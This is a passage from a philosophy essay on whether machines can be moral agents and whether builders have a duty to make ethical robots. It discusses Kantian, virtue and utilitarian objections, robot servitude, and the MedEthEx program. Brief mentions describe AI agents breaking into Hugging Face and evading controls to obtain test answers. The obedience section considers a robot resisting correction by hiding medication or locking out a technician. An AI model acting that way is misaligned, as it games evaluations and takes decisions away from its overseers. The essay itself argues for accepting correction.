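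Floridi and Sanders can count a program as a moral agent because they separate agency from responsibility. A program can be a source of evil, in their sense, without deserving blame, and people can respond by modifying it or taking it out of use. Behdadi and Munthe worry that this may leave nobody to blame, as Sparrow feared with autonomous weapons.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to show how computers differ from human agents. It asks whether a program could rewrite itself so thoroughly that its designer would no longer be responsible for it. It concludes, in a passage Behdadi and Munthe quote, that the designer remains responsible because the limits the designer set still do much to determine how the program changes. That seems right, and a functionalist can accept it, since the program can be an agent while its designer is still responsible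 for it.

### Freedom and design

Deborah Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, starts from the account of action that most moral philosophy presupposes. On this account, an agent has mental states, including beliefs, desires and an "intending to act". These cause its outward behaviour, which has an effect on someone who can be helped or harmed. Johnson thinks computers easily meet every condition except having mental states. A computer's internal state can cause a signal that switches off a life-support machine, but the computer cannot intend to do it.

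Johnson explains the missing element with two men, John and Jack, who believe that Mary is about to do something reprehensible. Both want to stop her and both see a gun. John picks it up and shoots, while Jack does nothing. John has an intending to act that Jack lacks, and Johnson says it comes from John's freedom. She admits this freedom is somewhat mysterious but thinks morality would make no sense without it.

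Some computer systems are also non-deterministic, and Johnson considers whether that might make them free. She answers that we can't know whether their indeterminism is like ours in the way that matters. That uncertainty doesn't support her conclusion that computers "can never be" independent moral agents. Many philosophers also hold that people could be free even if everything they did had prior causes. If they are right, indeterminism isn't what we should be looking for. Behdadi and Munthe note that the debate about machines has largely overlooked this older dispute.

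Johnson's other argument is that machines are human products, however independently they behave. She imagines a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in them and gets better at it with practice. Eventually neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works, but "it learns as it was programmed to learn". The usual reply is that people are products too. Parents supply a child's genes and much of her upbringing, so if being shaped by others rules out moral agency, people aren't moral agents either.

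The reply shows that having been designed doesn't disqualify a machine from being a moral agent. But a company can often copy, retrain or switch off its system, which parents can't do to a grown-up daughter, and the reply doesn't account for this difference in control. This is a reason to hold the company answerable for as long as it keeps that control, whether or not the system is a moral agent.

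Johnson firmly denies that computers are moral agents, but she still gives their makers a good deal of responsibility. She calls machines "moral entities" because people have deliberately made them ready to behave in certain ways. If a child steps on a landmine years after a war, the mine goes off without anyone's help, but its designer and the soldiers who laid it are still part of the explanation. She also thinks that designers and users who can't foresee what their learning program will do are taking a risk with other people.

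### Consciousness and acting for reasons

Behdadi and Munthe find two main arguments for requiring a moral agent to be conscious. One is that an agent needs feelings such as compassion to judge a situation competently. The other is that praise and blame are pointless if the recipient can't feel pride or shame. Sparrow gives a similar reason for saying that nobody could punish a robot.

In Kenneth Himma's influential account, a moral agent must be able to choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and correctly apply moral rules in paradigm cases. He thinks these abilities presuppose consciousness, but Behdadi and Munthe report that he allows that a machine could be conscious if it were sophisticated enough and sufficiently like us. He therefore supports the second step of the argument against the duty while leaving the third open. Carissa Véliz calls algorithms "moral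 zombies" and argues that without sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, they cannot respond to reasons or be autonomous.

*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler 2025), the most thorough recent reply, argues that four capacities a moral agent needs could each exist without experience.

The first is intentional action, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. A woman who packs her passport for Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but having that belief doesn't feel like anything. The second is having moral concepts. A machine that had never felt pain could still know that those who feel pain want it to stop and that causing it is usually wrong. Semler thinks this is enough for the machine to know its obligations.

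The third capacity, responsiveness to moral reasons, requires an agent to notice what is morally relevant, count it for or against an action, and change its decision if the reasons change. Semler's example is a man choosing between a quick way home that would injure a bystander and a slower one that would hurt nobody. He might notice the bystander and still not see the injury as a reason to take the slower route. Véliz objects that a real agent must "feel the pull" of its reasons. Semler answers that people often do, but that they also make moral decisions coolly, and sometimes against a strong feeling.

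The last is moral understanding, for which Semler borrows a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can also draw the verdict from the reasons and identify the reasons for a given verdict, in this case and in similar ones. Someone who obeys a moral rulebook might do the right thing without having any of these abilities.

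Semler makes a good case that these capacities don't require feelings by definition, but a machine might still need feelings to acquire them. A being that knows about suffering only from what others have told it may respond well to familiar kinds and miss a new one. That would be a serious defect in a nurse, but it wouldn't rule out moral agency, since unobservant people are still moral agents.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that even a robot whose decisions were as good as ours, or better, could not make them for the right reasons. Part of their argument is that nobody can reduce morality to a code, so nobody can program moral judgment. Semler replies that this is a problem about programming and has nothing to do with consciousness. The argument is also weaker against systems that learn from examples than against those that follow written rules. Purves, Jenkins and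 Strawser add that a machine could never have practical wisdom or the intuitions that people adjust against their principles when they reflect. Behdadi and Munthe say that, without independent support, this claim assumes what it ought to prove.

Part of the worry about reasons doesn't depend on what machines experience. Suppose two care robots call the nurse whenever a patient refuses her tablets, one because she could come to harm and the other because its makers have rewarded it for making calls. They would behave alike on most days, but differ if calling the nurse were bad for the patient, for instance if she had asked for an hour alone with her dying husband. A buyer has reason to care which robot they are getting, even if neither feels anything.

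### Character and upbringing

In *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, Sison and Redín (2021) object to the idea of machine moral agency using Aristotle's distinction between production (*poiesis*) and action (*praxis*). We can judge a product such as a house without knowing much about its builder, but we can't separate the goodness of a just action from the person who performs it. Sison and Redín hold that machines only produce, and they compare calling a cash machine honest to a child calling her teddy bear good.

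They apply this to explicit ethical agents too. Such a machine can choose the means to a goal, but people have chosen the goal, and the machine follows ethical rules just as it would follow any others. They also reject the comparison with chess programs that Moor, and later Formosa and Ryan, use to explain explicit ethical agents. A chess player can be good at chess and nothing else, but moral agency extends to everything a person does, so competence in a single field doesn't amount to it.

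The point about breadth is good. We would hesitate to call a man kind if he was gentle with patients and cruel to everyone else. But that is an objection to praising him, and his patients may have no complaint. The point about algorithms is weaker. In a large neural network, the "algorithm" is a vast set of numerical settings that nobody wrote as rules, and saying the network can't depart from them is a bit like saying a person can't depart from her brain.

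Michael Pritchard, in *Moral Machines?* (2012), makes a different complaint, that Wallach and Allen write seriously about approaching full moral agency in small steps but don't address how such machines would develop morally. We take this question seriously with children because we hope they will become full moral agents and we mean to give them responsibilities. Pritchard asks whether there could be a comparable account of moral education for a partly formed machine.

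Wallach and Allen discuss machines that learn from experience, but raising a child involves more than teaching her. Adults limit what a six-year-old may decide, watch her while she learns and give her more freedom as she earns it. They wouldn't put her in charge of her grandmother's heart medicine because she was making good progress. A firm may be tempted to trust a half-finished machine in that way, particularly once it has paid for one. Pritchard's question therefore suggests that anyone who builds a partial moral agent also owes it to people to supervise the machine as adults would a child. It doesn't show that such agents are impossible.

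### A dog, a chess program, a care robot and a language model

Four examples show how much these accounts differ: a trained therapy dog, a chess program that learns from its games, a care robot that adapts to its patient and can tell when a refused tablet matters, and a software agent built on a language model. The philosophers discuss only some of these cases, so most of the verdicts below come from applying each account's conditions.

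| Account | Dog | Chess program | Care robot | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | Yes | An agent, but not a moral one | Yes | Depends on the level of abstraction |
| Johnson | No | No | No, but a moral entity | No, but a moral entity |
| Himma | No, because it can't apply moral rules | No | Not unless conscious | Not unless conscious |
| Véliz | Sentient, but probably not | No | Not unless sentient | Not unless sentient |
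| Semler | No, because it lacks moral concepts | No | Only if it understands its reasons | Possibly, but unproven |
| Sison and Redín | No | No | No | No |

The chess program need not count as a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders can exclude it because its moves do no good or harm, and Semler because it lacks moral concepts.

A dog feels things but can't explain itself, while a language model can explain itself at length but nobody knows whether it feels anything. Floridi and Sanders count animals as possible moral agents, while Semler's conditions exclude dogs for the same reason that they exclude toddlers. An essay from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute takes up a comparison between service dogs and intelligent machines that the philosopher John Sullins considered, and argues that the dog can have a place in a network of responsible agents but the machine can't. Yet few people would excuse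 the trainer if a dog bit someone, so anyone who holds the dog partly responsible must still assign much of the responsibility to the trainer.

The language-model agent is the hardest to place. On Floridi and Sanders's conditions, it is interactive, and once started it can keep working without further input. Whether it is adaptable depends on the level at which it is described. Over a long task, it changes how it responds based on what it has read and done, but the underlying network usually stays fixed while people use it, so at that level its rules don't change.

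A current model also does well on much of Hills's list. It can explain why it is wrong to read a stranger's letters and apply the same reasons to a stranger's email. Sison and Redín's complaint about narrow competence fits it less well than it fits a chess program, because the model will discuss almost any subject. Formosa and Ryan say that an explicit ethical agent able to act well in nearly every situation would be the functional equivalent of a full one, but a model that can talk about nearly every situation may not act well in it. The agent that noted the objection to the Hugging Face break-in still carried on, and so failed to exercise what Semler calls regulative control, the ability to change a decision when the reasons require it. A single failure doesn't prove that the ability is missing, since people also do things they know to be wrong. Showing that the model has it would take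 many cases that differed only in their moral facts, with the model's conduct changing as those facts changed.

Semler's argument is about what is possible, and it doesn't claim that existing systems have moral concepts. A sceptic could accept it and still deny that today's language models are agents in more than a thin sense, on the grounds that developers set their objectives and the models can't reflect critically on those objectives and revise them. Semler's paper makes it harder to argue that no machine can be a moral agent, but it doesn't show that any machine is one.

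### Whether an ethical robot has to be a moral agent

The argument against the duty also depends on its first step, that an ethical robot would have to be a moral agent. Wallach and Allen would dispute that step. The functional morality they want engineers to build is less than full moral agency, and so is the morality of Moor's explicit ethical agent. Formosa and Ryan deliberately leave consciousness and free will aside. If "ethical robot" means a machine of this kind, even a proof that no machine can be a full moral agent wouldn't show that nobody can build an ethical robot.

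Michael and Susan Anderson similarly distinguish doing the right thing from being responsible for it. They require only that the machine act correctly and be able to justify its action by citing an acceptable principle. That requirement is a little too weak, because a machine could cite a principle that had nothing to do with what it did. Functional morality is a better standard because it requires the morally relevant feature to affect the choice.

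Parthemore and Whitby (2012), in *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artefacts*, argue against Wallach that a moral agent must have the right reasons and use the right means, as well as produce the right results. They also require it to be alive in some sense, though not necessarily a biological one, to be conscious of itself, to have a concept of morality and to belong to a community of moral agents. Yet they accept that it may be appropriate, and sometimes morally required, to treat a machine that isn't a moral agent as if it were one. DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, is more hopeful about machines. She requires a body, learning, empathy and an aim at the good, but not humanlike consciousness. A robot that only follows rules also fails her test, but she thinks such robots could still be extremely important in preventing atrocities in war.

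People who disagree about moral agency can agree that a machine without it may be worth having, because the duty is owed to the people the machine affects. Suppose two care robots treat a patient equally well, and would do so in any situation she might put them in, but only one of them is conscious. If her claim is to safe and considerate treatment, both robots meet it. Her claim gives the builders no reason to add consciousness, even if they knew how.

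She may also be owed company from someone who is glad to see her, and if Véliz is right about machines, no robot can offer that. A care agency that sent a robot instead of a visitor would then fail her, however well the robot behaved, but the remedy would be to send a visitor.

Behdadi and Munthe propose that philosophers ask how far machines should take part in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as holding someone responsible, instead of asking which conditions an artificial moral agent must satisfy. For the care robot, this means asking who must apologise to the patient after a mistake, whether her family may rely on the robot's explanation, and who has the authority to correct it. People can settle these questions without first agreeing about consciousness. The answers may differ, as it could be sensible to ask the robot for its reasons but pointless to punish it.

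They also suggest that, as a precaution, when we can't tell which machines are moral agents, we should risk treating some non-agents as agents rather than risk excluding real ones. This is less cautious than it sounds, because treating a mere machine as an agent could give its makers an excuse, a danger Wallach and Allen acknowledged when they wrote about passing the buck. The precaution would be safer if people applied it to one practice at a time and never used it to reduce the makers' responsibility.

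### Which duties need a full moral agent

The conditional duty doesn't require the machine to be a moral agent. Johnson could accept the duty as readily as Floridi and Sanders could, since it applies only to the people who build and run machines. Even Sison and Redín, who reject the need for artificial moral agents, want people to use practical wisdom in designing and deploying intelligent machines. The duty also requires moral considerations to guide what the machine does, because otherwise its good behaviour may stop when circumstances change.

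Full moral agency matters when someone proposes that a machine should take over a person's responsibility as well as her work. A hospital may let a robot notice that a patient has stopped eating, or even judge whether she is lucid, without the robot being a full moral agent. But the robot would have to be one to be responsible for letting her die. The machines that Dietrich proposes as humanity's successors would also need lives worth living. It is harder to say whether a machine with human abilities would need full moral agency to have the good character that Wallach and Vallor want in it. They describe moral agents as having a rich, embodied understanding of moral life, and Semler doubts that most human beings have such an understanding.

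If Himma or Véliz is right about what agency requires, nobody can have a duty to build a machine that is morally responsible for what it does until someone knows how to make a machine conscious. It would also be wrong to give today's machines roles that require a responsible agent. The hospital could still use its robot, and might still owe the patient a morally sensitive one, but a doctor would have to answer for the decision.

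## Whether the duty contradicts itself

The philosopher Ryan Tonkens complained in 2009 that machine ethicists often ask whether engineers can put a moral theory into a machine but never whether the theory allows them to. He thought a theory should pass both tests. Let B(T) stand for building a machine that follows theory T. T fails the second test if it implies O(¬B(T)), which means that engineers ought not to build such a machine. They would violate T by building one.

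### A Kantian machine that condemns its own making

Tonkens applied the test to Kant, whose supreme principle of morality, the categorical imperative, has several versions. The formula of universal law tells people to act only on a maxim (the rule behind an action) that they could also will everyone to follow. The formula of humanity tells them to treat rational beings always as ends in themselves and never merely as means. White, in *Autonomous Reboot*, quotes Tonkens's argument at length, and its main steps are these:

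1. A machine that follows Kant's ethics must be a Kantian moral agent, which means that it is rational and free.
2. Anything rational and free is an end in itself.
3. Machine ethicists would build such machines to serve human purposes, and so would treat them merely as means.
4. So building a Kantian machine violates Kant's ethics.

Tonkens adds that the builders would have to treat the machine as an equal member of the moral community, with rights like ours. He assumes that machine ethicists don't want this, and says that anyone who does must argue for it.

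He also sees a conflict over freedom. Machine ethicists want a robot that always acts ethically, and they would get one by fixing its actions in advance with rules, whereas Kant's moral agents can do wrong. *What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?* concludes that a genuine moral agent must be able to act immorally, so we cannot morally want robots to be genuine moral agents. For example, few patients would want a care robot that was free to poison them, even if it refrained out of respect for the moral law.

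Kant allowed for rational beings that never go wrong. He held that God and the angels have holy wills, which necessarily agree with the moral law, so duty doesn't apply to them. Benossi and Bernecker, in *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics*, doubt that robots are like this. A self-driving car can have a rule about protecting life that conflicts with a lower-level rule about comfort, which makes it more like a human being with inclinations than an angel.

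The fact that the machine has a purpose is not enough to support the third premise of Tonkens's argument. A couple may want a child partly so that someone will take over the farm, but they treat her merely as a means only if they refuse to let her do anything else. Tonkens says in a note to his later paper that a machine has no autonomy to violate until its makers have given it some. Any wrong in making it must therefore lie in what the makers plan to do afterwards. Kant would condemn the maxim of someone who plans to create a free agent and own it, but not that of someone who would let it leave. However, a firm that let its care robots leave would soon go out of business, so the premise probably holds for most commercial projects.

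It is also unclear who would be contradicting themselves. A woman whose parents had her only for her labour can be a good Kantian and believe that they did wrong. A machine could likewise condemn its makers without being inconsistent. An engineer who professed Kant's ethics while breaking it would be inconsistent. A utilitarian firm that installed Kantian principles because patients liked them would be consistent, though its machine would judge that the firm had acted wrongly.

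Tonkens's charge therefore defeats the duty to build ethical robots only if that duty rests on Kant's ethics and requires free machines. The duty reconstructed from Wallach and Allen rests instead on the less contested claim that people have to protection from machines that others deploy around them.

White accepts much of Tonkens's reading of Kant, including that an authentic Kantian machine must be able to act immorally, but comes to the opposite conclusion: we are categorically required to create fully autonomous machines and to give human rights to the right kind of machine. White also compares engineers to parents, who may have to answer both for what their children do and for abusing them. The comparison is a good argument that we would have duties to a free machine once it exists, but not that we have a duty to create one.

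### Running Kant's test without being Kant's agent

The simplest reply to Tonkens is to deny his first premise. A machine with functional morality need not be rational and free in Kant's sense, and if it isn't, nobody wrongs it by using it. Benossi and Bernecker give a Kantian reason to think that no robot is rational and free in that sense. On their reading, people are autonomous because they make the moral law binding on themselves. A robot's rules come from what Kant called an "alien hand", whether engineers wrote them or the robot learned them from data, and they think the robot can't give those rules any authority of its own.

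That saves the builders from treating an end in itself as a tool, but it raises the question of whether such a machine follows Kant at all. Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, says that a machine can follow Kant's principle without being the kind of agent Kant had in mind. A child who tells the truth because her parents insist on it does something good before she understands why. Similarly, a machine could apply the universal-law test to its proposed actions and be constrained by it, even though the machine could not be held to account. Sanwoolu chooses the universal-law formula because Kant's other formulas refer to wills and rational nature, and relies on scholars who think that all the formulas give the same results.

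Others have tried to write the test as a program. In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) expressed the categorical imperative in a logic of obligation, put it into a theorem prover (software that checks proofs) and tested how well it matched what a Kantian would expect. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) also makes the universal-law formula an axiom, and applies it to an action together with its purpose. The purpose can change the result. For example, a care robot might keep a patient's diagnosis from a visitor to protect the patient's privacy, or because the agency that owns the robot wants to conceal a mistake.

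Stating the maxim is harder than testing it. Sanwoolu gives the example of a promise to pay Toby $5,000, made under duress. The money is due if the maxim is to keep one's promises, but not if it is to break promises made under duress. People use practical judgment to see that the duress matters. Sanwoolu thinks language models have a functional equivalent of this judgment in self-attention, the mechanism that weighs each word in a passage against the others.

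To illustrate this, Sanwoolu asked Google's Gemini to act as a Kantian and assess Harry, who had baked bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini described Harry's maxim as using the oven even though it wasted energy, and found that the maxim failed the test. When Sanwoolu asked for other possible maxims, Gemini suggested that Harry might be unable to afford a better oven and called this version "trickier", though nothing about Harry had changed. The exchange shows that a model can produce Kantian reasoning when asked, but a machine that can redescribe an action until it reaches a more lenient verdict isn't constrained much by that reasoning. People do this too, which is one reason they need other people to argue with.

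A machine that ran the test well would apply Kant's rules without accepting any obligation to obey them, much as accounting software applies tax law. White objects that this reduces moral agency to following rules imposed from outside and leaves out the good will, which Kant thought gave an action its moral worth. That seems right as an account of Kant. But a patient whose robot never lies to her gets the protection she is owed, even if the robot deserves no praise for its honesty.

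Such a machine would also have no reason to condemn its makers. Their maxim would be something like "when I need a considerate tool, I will build one that has no will of its own". Everyone could act on this maxim without defeating anyone's purpose.

### Virtue, utility and mixed designs

In a second paper, *Out of Character* (2012), Tonkens extended the charge to virtue ethics, the theory that Wallach and Allen had taken as their model. He argued that creating virtuous autonomous machines would violate some of the theory's central tenets and so would be impermissible under the theory itself.

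Some of Tonkens's reasons concern the machine. Flourishing is central to virtue ethics, and he adopts the idea that what counts as flourishing depends on a thing's purpose, whether that purpose comes from nature or a manufacturer. He also argues that assigning duties to an autonomous machine without its consent may be as wrong as doing so to a person. His bluntest example is the sex robot. If it could refuse, people would have to ask whether ignoring its refusal was rape. If its makers gave it autonomy in everything except the ability to refuse, he thinks the result might be "forced concubinage".

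These two ideas are hard to reconcile. If a machine flourishes by fulfilling the purpose its manufacturer gave it, a care robot flourishes by looking after its patients, and service deprives it of nothing. Tonkens's complaint must then rest on consent, which matters only for a machine with a will of its own. He exempts machines that only give moral advice, and he allows virtue ethics a role in near-term projects to make systems sensitive to ethical considerations. He also sees no sign that a consistent design is impossible. This charge therefore doesn't apply to most robots with functional morality either.

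His other reasons concern the makers and apply to more cases. Tonkens says that engineers are human beings first, so their profession can't turn a human vice into a virtue. He also borrows the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse's point that people can act callously even when they act within their rights. That criticism applies even if the robot has no interests. Suppose a firm made a robot that begged its owner to stop hurting it, and sold it to people who enjoyed ignoring the begging. We could object to the character of everyone involved while being quite sure that the robot felt nothing.

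Few people have tried to build the machines Tonkens objected to. Stenseke (2021), in *Artificial virtuous agents*, observed that people had often recommended virtue ethics for machines but hardly anyone had tried to implement its core tenets. The paper set out to show how this could be done.

It is harder to show that utilitarianism contradicts itself in this way, because it has no separate rule against using someone as a means. It permits building a utilitarian machine whenever that would have the best consequences. The machine might later calculate that its own creation had been a mistake, for instance because it had put good carers out of work and helped few patients. A consistent utilitarian could accept that as a finding about the facts.

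Utilitarianism could also fail Tonkens's test in a less obvious way. Patients might be happier and safer with robots that never lie to them than with robots that work out the benefits of each lie. Utilitarianism would then require engineers to build the robots that never lie, which follow some other theory, and so it would imply O(¬B(T)) for itself. This is awkward for anyone who wants to build a utilitarian robot, but not for a duty to build ethical robots, since utilitarianism would still require engineers to build a particular kind of ethical robot.

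Mixed designs mostly avoid the charge too. If a machine weighs several pro tanto duties, as the Andersons' programs do, one of them might count against creating an agent for service, but others could outweigh it. A robot that works in a single domain may have no principles about manufacturing robots. Its principles might cover only medication, privacy and when to call a nurse.

### Servants to whom nobody owes anything

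The word "robot" comes from the Czech for drudgery or servitude, as Formosa and Ryan note when they discuss a second charge of incoherence. It doesn't depend on which theory the machine follows:

1. A robot with good enough moral judgment would be a moral agent.
2. Every moral agent is also a moral patient.
3. Making a moral patient serve others without its consent wrongs it.
4. People want ethical robots so that the robots will serve them.
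5. So anyone who builds ethical robots for their intended use will wrong them.

Tonkens supports the second premise by arguing that anything that meets the accepted definition of a moral agent is also a moral patient, and that denying machines respect just because they aren't human would be inconsistent. Babies are patients without being agents, but every agent we have met so far has also been a patient, perhaps only because they were all people. In *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, Misselhorn (2022) argues that artificial systems form their own category and can be moral agents in a functional sense without being full moral agents. If so, we can't use a definition worked out with adults and babies in mind to settle whether such a system has interests.

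In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson uses "slaves" to mean "servants you own". She holds that having servants is good provided no one is dehumanised, that a robot can be a servant without being a person, and that it is right for people to own robots. She also thinks it would be wrong to let people believe that their robots are persons. She infers from this that it would be wrong to build robots to which we owed personhood.

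In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson defends the last point by arguing that societies construct both their machines and their ethical systems, so what place AI should have in society is a question that no factual discovery can settle. She thinks we are unlikely to construct a coherent ethics in which giving machines moral standing would be right, and concludes that we are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to."

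Ethics may not be up to us to that extent. People can decide whether to build a machine that suffers, but once it exists, they can't make its suffering unimportant by agreeing that it is. Slave-owning societies had ethical systems that excluded slaves, but the slaves were still wronged. This objection doesn't defeat Bryson's advice to builders and may even strengthen it. Someone who can't look after a dog shouldn't get one, precisely because the dog's needs will matter whatever the owner thinks.

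Benossi and Bernecker argue that it is morally permissible to prevent robots from attaining moral personhood, because the intention behind doing so accords with respect for human life and its rational nature. Their conclusion is compatible with but weaker than Bryson's view that we must not create such robots.

Bryson's rule doesn't conflict with the conditional duty. An agency can make its care robot sensitive enough to notice that a patient is frightened without giving it fears of its own. Formosa and Ryan's distinctions help show which machines the charge of slavery covers. Their pedestrian-counting car and simpler machines, such as robot vacuum cleaners, have no important moral status, so people can use them as they like. On the common view that rights require consciousness and free will, servitude may not wrong a general-purpose machine with advanced moral skills but no consciousness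 either. But abusing such a machine could still be wrong, particularly if it looked or talked like a person, because its owners might get used to treating people the same way. Kant gave a similar reason for not being cruel to animals. Only a conscious machine with a will of its own would clearly have a right not to be a slave.

Formosa and Ryan also suggest that social robots could discourage bad treatment by shutting down or refusing to cooperate. That might improve their owners' manners, but it also encourages people to think of the robot as a person, which Bryson says we should avoid. It would also be a poor design for a care robot, because a confused patient who hits the robot still needs her medication.

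Tonkens leaves open whether giving a robot a say in its purpose would be enough to answer the charge, and doubts that developers intend to offer it one. If its makers had instead designed it to want to serve, its agreement would be weak evidence that the arrangement was fair. The same would be true of the contentment of a person whose employers had raised her from birth to want nothing else.

The two duties could still conflict in practice, because nobody knows exactly what would make a machine a moral patient. On Semler's argument, moral judgment could improve indefinitely without any experience. But if feelings help an agent notice unfamiliar kinds of suffering, engineers who keep making a care robot more sensitive may eventually create something that can suffer. They should stop before that point, even if the people in its care would have been better off with the more sensitive machine.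 Those people could have human carers, or a simpler robot with a nurse on call, whereas engineers who had made a conscious being for a life of unwanted service could not undo this without doing it a further wrong.

### Obedience and judgment

Suppose the woman with the care robot refuses her evening tablet, and her daughter, who pays for the robot, tells it to crush the tablet into her mother's yoghurt. If the robot always obeys, its conduct can be no better than its instructions. If it acts on its own judgment, it may refuse, which would be right if the mother is lucid and knows what she is turning down, but could be a serious mistake if she is badly confused and her doctor has approved hiding the medicine. The daughter might then ask a technician to change the robot's settings, and a robot convinced it was right would seem to have a reason to stop him.

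The third charge generalises from cases like this:

1. An ethical robot acts on its own moral judgment, even against orders.
2. A robot that does so will sometimes refuse its owner and resist correction.
3. Nobody ought to deploy a robot that people can't correct.
4. So nobody ought to deploy an ethical robot.

If this is sound, the conditional duty requires deployers to give a robot the very capacity that makes it unfit for deployment.

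Tonkens saw one half of the problem, obedience, in military robots. He said that the kind of killer robot armies want could not hold its fire after a sound order to shoot, and that this showed it was not free. White adds that an agent controlled by a "moral governor", White's phrase for Arkin's device, is not a moral agent in Kant's sense.

Yet Arkin's governor blocks some attacks, because its rules override the operator's orders. A care agency could likewise instruct its robots to give hidden medication only with a doctor's approval. The robot would then refuse the daughter's request without needing a conscience of its own. Where designers can foresee the conflict, a robot can behave ethically by obeying the right people, so the first premise is too strong.

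It is more plausible in cases that nobody foresaw, which are the main reason for wanting robots with moral judgment. But the second premise treats refusing and resisting as inseparable. If the robot won't crush the tablet and says why, the daughter can ring the doctor or do it herself. If it hides the tablets, lies about them or locks the technician out, it takes the decision away from everyone else. A junior nurse may refuse to give an injection she believes is wrong, but she may not lock the consultant out of the ward. We don't think less of her conscience for accepting that limit, because she knows that she could be mistaken and that others must be able to put it right.

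A robot's makers have more reason to build in this restraint, because they can't yet check its judgment well and every copy they sell may have the same fault. A robot could therefore be free to decline an order while still accepting correction. This seems the best answer to the charge of contradiction, but it has drawbacks on both sides.

One problem is that refusing can be as dangerous as acting, for instance if the robot won't unlock the front door for a patient who has smelled smoke. Whether the robot may refuse has to depend on what happens if nobody else steps in. Refusal gives people time to think in the yoghurt case but not when the door is locked, so the patient needs some way to open it herself.

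The other drawback is that people who correct a robot may make it worse. If the robot refuses the daughter on Monday but does as she asks on Tuesday, after the technician's visit, it has protected her mother for only a day. Winfield showed with an ethical robot that such a change might take very little work. The robot can't prevent the change itself without resisting correction, so the agency would have to limit who may change the settings, keep a record of every change and let somebody acting for the patient see that record.

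Leaving moral judgment out of a robot wouldn't guarantee obedience, either. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face evaded their controls largely to get test answers, so a machine can resist people without morally objecting to what they want.

The conflict is strongest for the utilitarian machines that escape Tonkens's charge most easily. In *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, Della Foresta (2020) imagines two self-driving cars that communicate with each other on a crowded motorway, one carrying five people and the other carrying one. A third vehicle veers towards the first car. Braking or accelerating would endanger many others, but if the second car runs itself off the road, the first can move into its lane. Della Foresta concludes that the second car must do this, though its only passenger may be injured or killed.

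The passenger has not agreed to this and has no time to object. Della Foresta points out that buyers might prefer a car that always protected the people inside it, but in his example such a car would leave more people hurt. He also rejects a car that stops and calls for help when it meets a dilemma, since the delay could harm many people. In his view, the passenger's wishes matter only insofar as they affect the total outcome. Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by settling the rule in advance and requiring sellers to explain it. Some buyers would still dislike the rule, but the car would be following a public decision that they could try to change, rather than deciding for itself how to treat its passenger.

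None of this would help with a full moral agent. If its owner could rewrite its principles whenever they became inconvenient, the owner would be treating a free being as a tool. If the owner couldn't, a firm would have put a powerful machine that nobody had the right to correct into someone's home. Formosa and Ryan expect full agents to refuse work and demand rights if people treat them badly, and the agents might well be justified in doing so. A care agency has no good way to meet both the robot's claims and the patient's, and can avoid the choice only by using machines that have no such claims.

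## What has been built, and whether the duty can be met

According to the principle that "ought" implies "can", which philosophers usually trace to Kant, people have a duty to do something only if they can do it. In symbols, this is O(A) → ◇A, where ◇A means "A is possible". A doctor has no duty to cure a disease that nobody can cure. She may still have a duty to look for a cure if one might exist and the search does some good, even if it only eases her patients' symptoms. If she knows that the search is hopeless and is using up money other patients need, she ought to stop.

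If nobody can make ethical robots, an unconditional duty to make them, O(E), therefore lapses, while the conditional duty, O(D → E), becomes O(¬D), a duty to keep robots out of places where they would need moral judgment. A care agency couldn't excuse a careless robot by saying that nobody knew how to make a better one, just as an airline couldn't excuse an unsafe plane that way.

In Big Questions Online's *Can Machines Become Moral?*, the philosopher Don Howard argues that only research can establish what machines can do. He recalls that in the 1830s Auguste Comte declared that science could never discover what the sun was made of, just as physicists were developing the method that would do it. Howard concludes that engineers and philosophers must start building as much moral competence as possible into robots already in use or soon to come. Comte's mistake is a good reason not to say "never",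 but optimists have a poor record too. Allen remarked that people in artificial intelligence had spent more than 50 years predicting machines equal to humans in another 50. Even the most moral competence that engineers can build into a robot may be too little for a particular job, so we need to look at what people have built.

### Scoring a refusal

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a program called MedEthEx. When a competent adult patient refuses a treatment, the program advises the health worker whether to try again to change the patient's mind or accept the decision.

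Their earlier program, Jeremy, followed Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. For each person an action would affect, the user entered how pleasant or unpleasant the result would be, from 2 to −2, and how likely it was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplied the two numbers for each person, added up the products and recommended the action with the highest total. The arithmetic was easy, but the team rejected the theory because it could justify killing one person to save five.

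For MedEthEx they turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that we have several prima facie duties but left intuition to decide which was strongest in a given case. The team wanted a rule for this, so they had the program learn one from cases in which they thought ethicists agreed. They used three duties from medical ethics: preventing harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. Each option gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction.

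The program learned from the four cases below. The scores are for harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs | 2, 2, −1 | −2, −2, 2 | Accept |
| A drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours that it is unsafe | 0, 1, −1 | 0, −1, 1 | Accept |
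| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | 1, 1, −1 | −1, −1, 1 | Try again |
| Simple surgery to remove a large growth on his face, because he is resigned to being an outcast | 0, 2, −1 | 0, −2, 1 | Try again |

To compare two options, the program subtracts the scores of one from those of the other. Let h, b and a be the differences for harm, benefit and autonomy. In the antibiotic case, accepting minus trying again gives h = −4, b = −4 and a = 3. The program learned that one option is better than another if at least one of these conditions holds:

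- a ≥ 3
- h ≥ −1, b ≥ −3 and a ≥ −1
- h ≥ 1 and a ≥ −2
- b ≥ 3 and a ≥ −2

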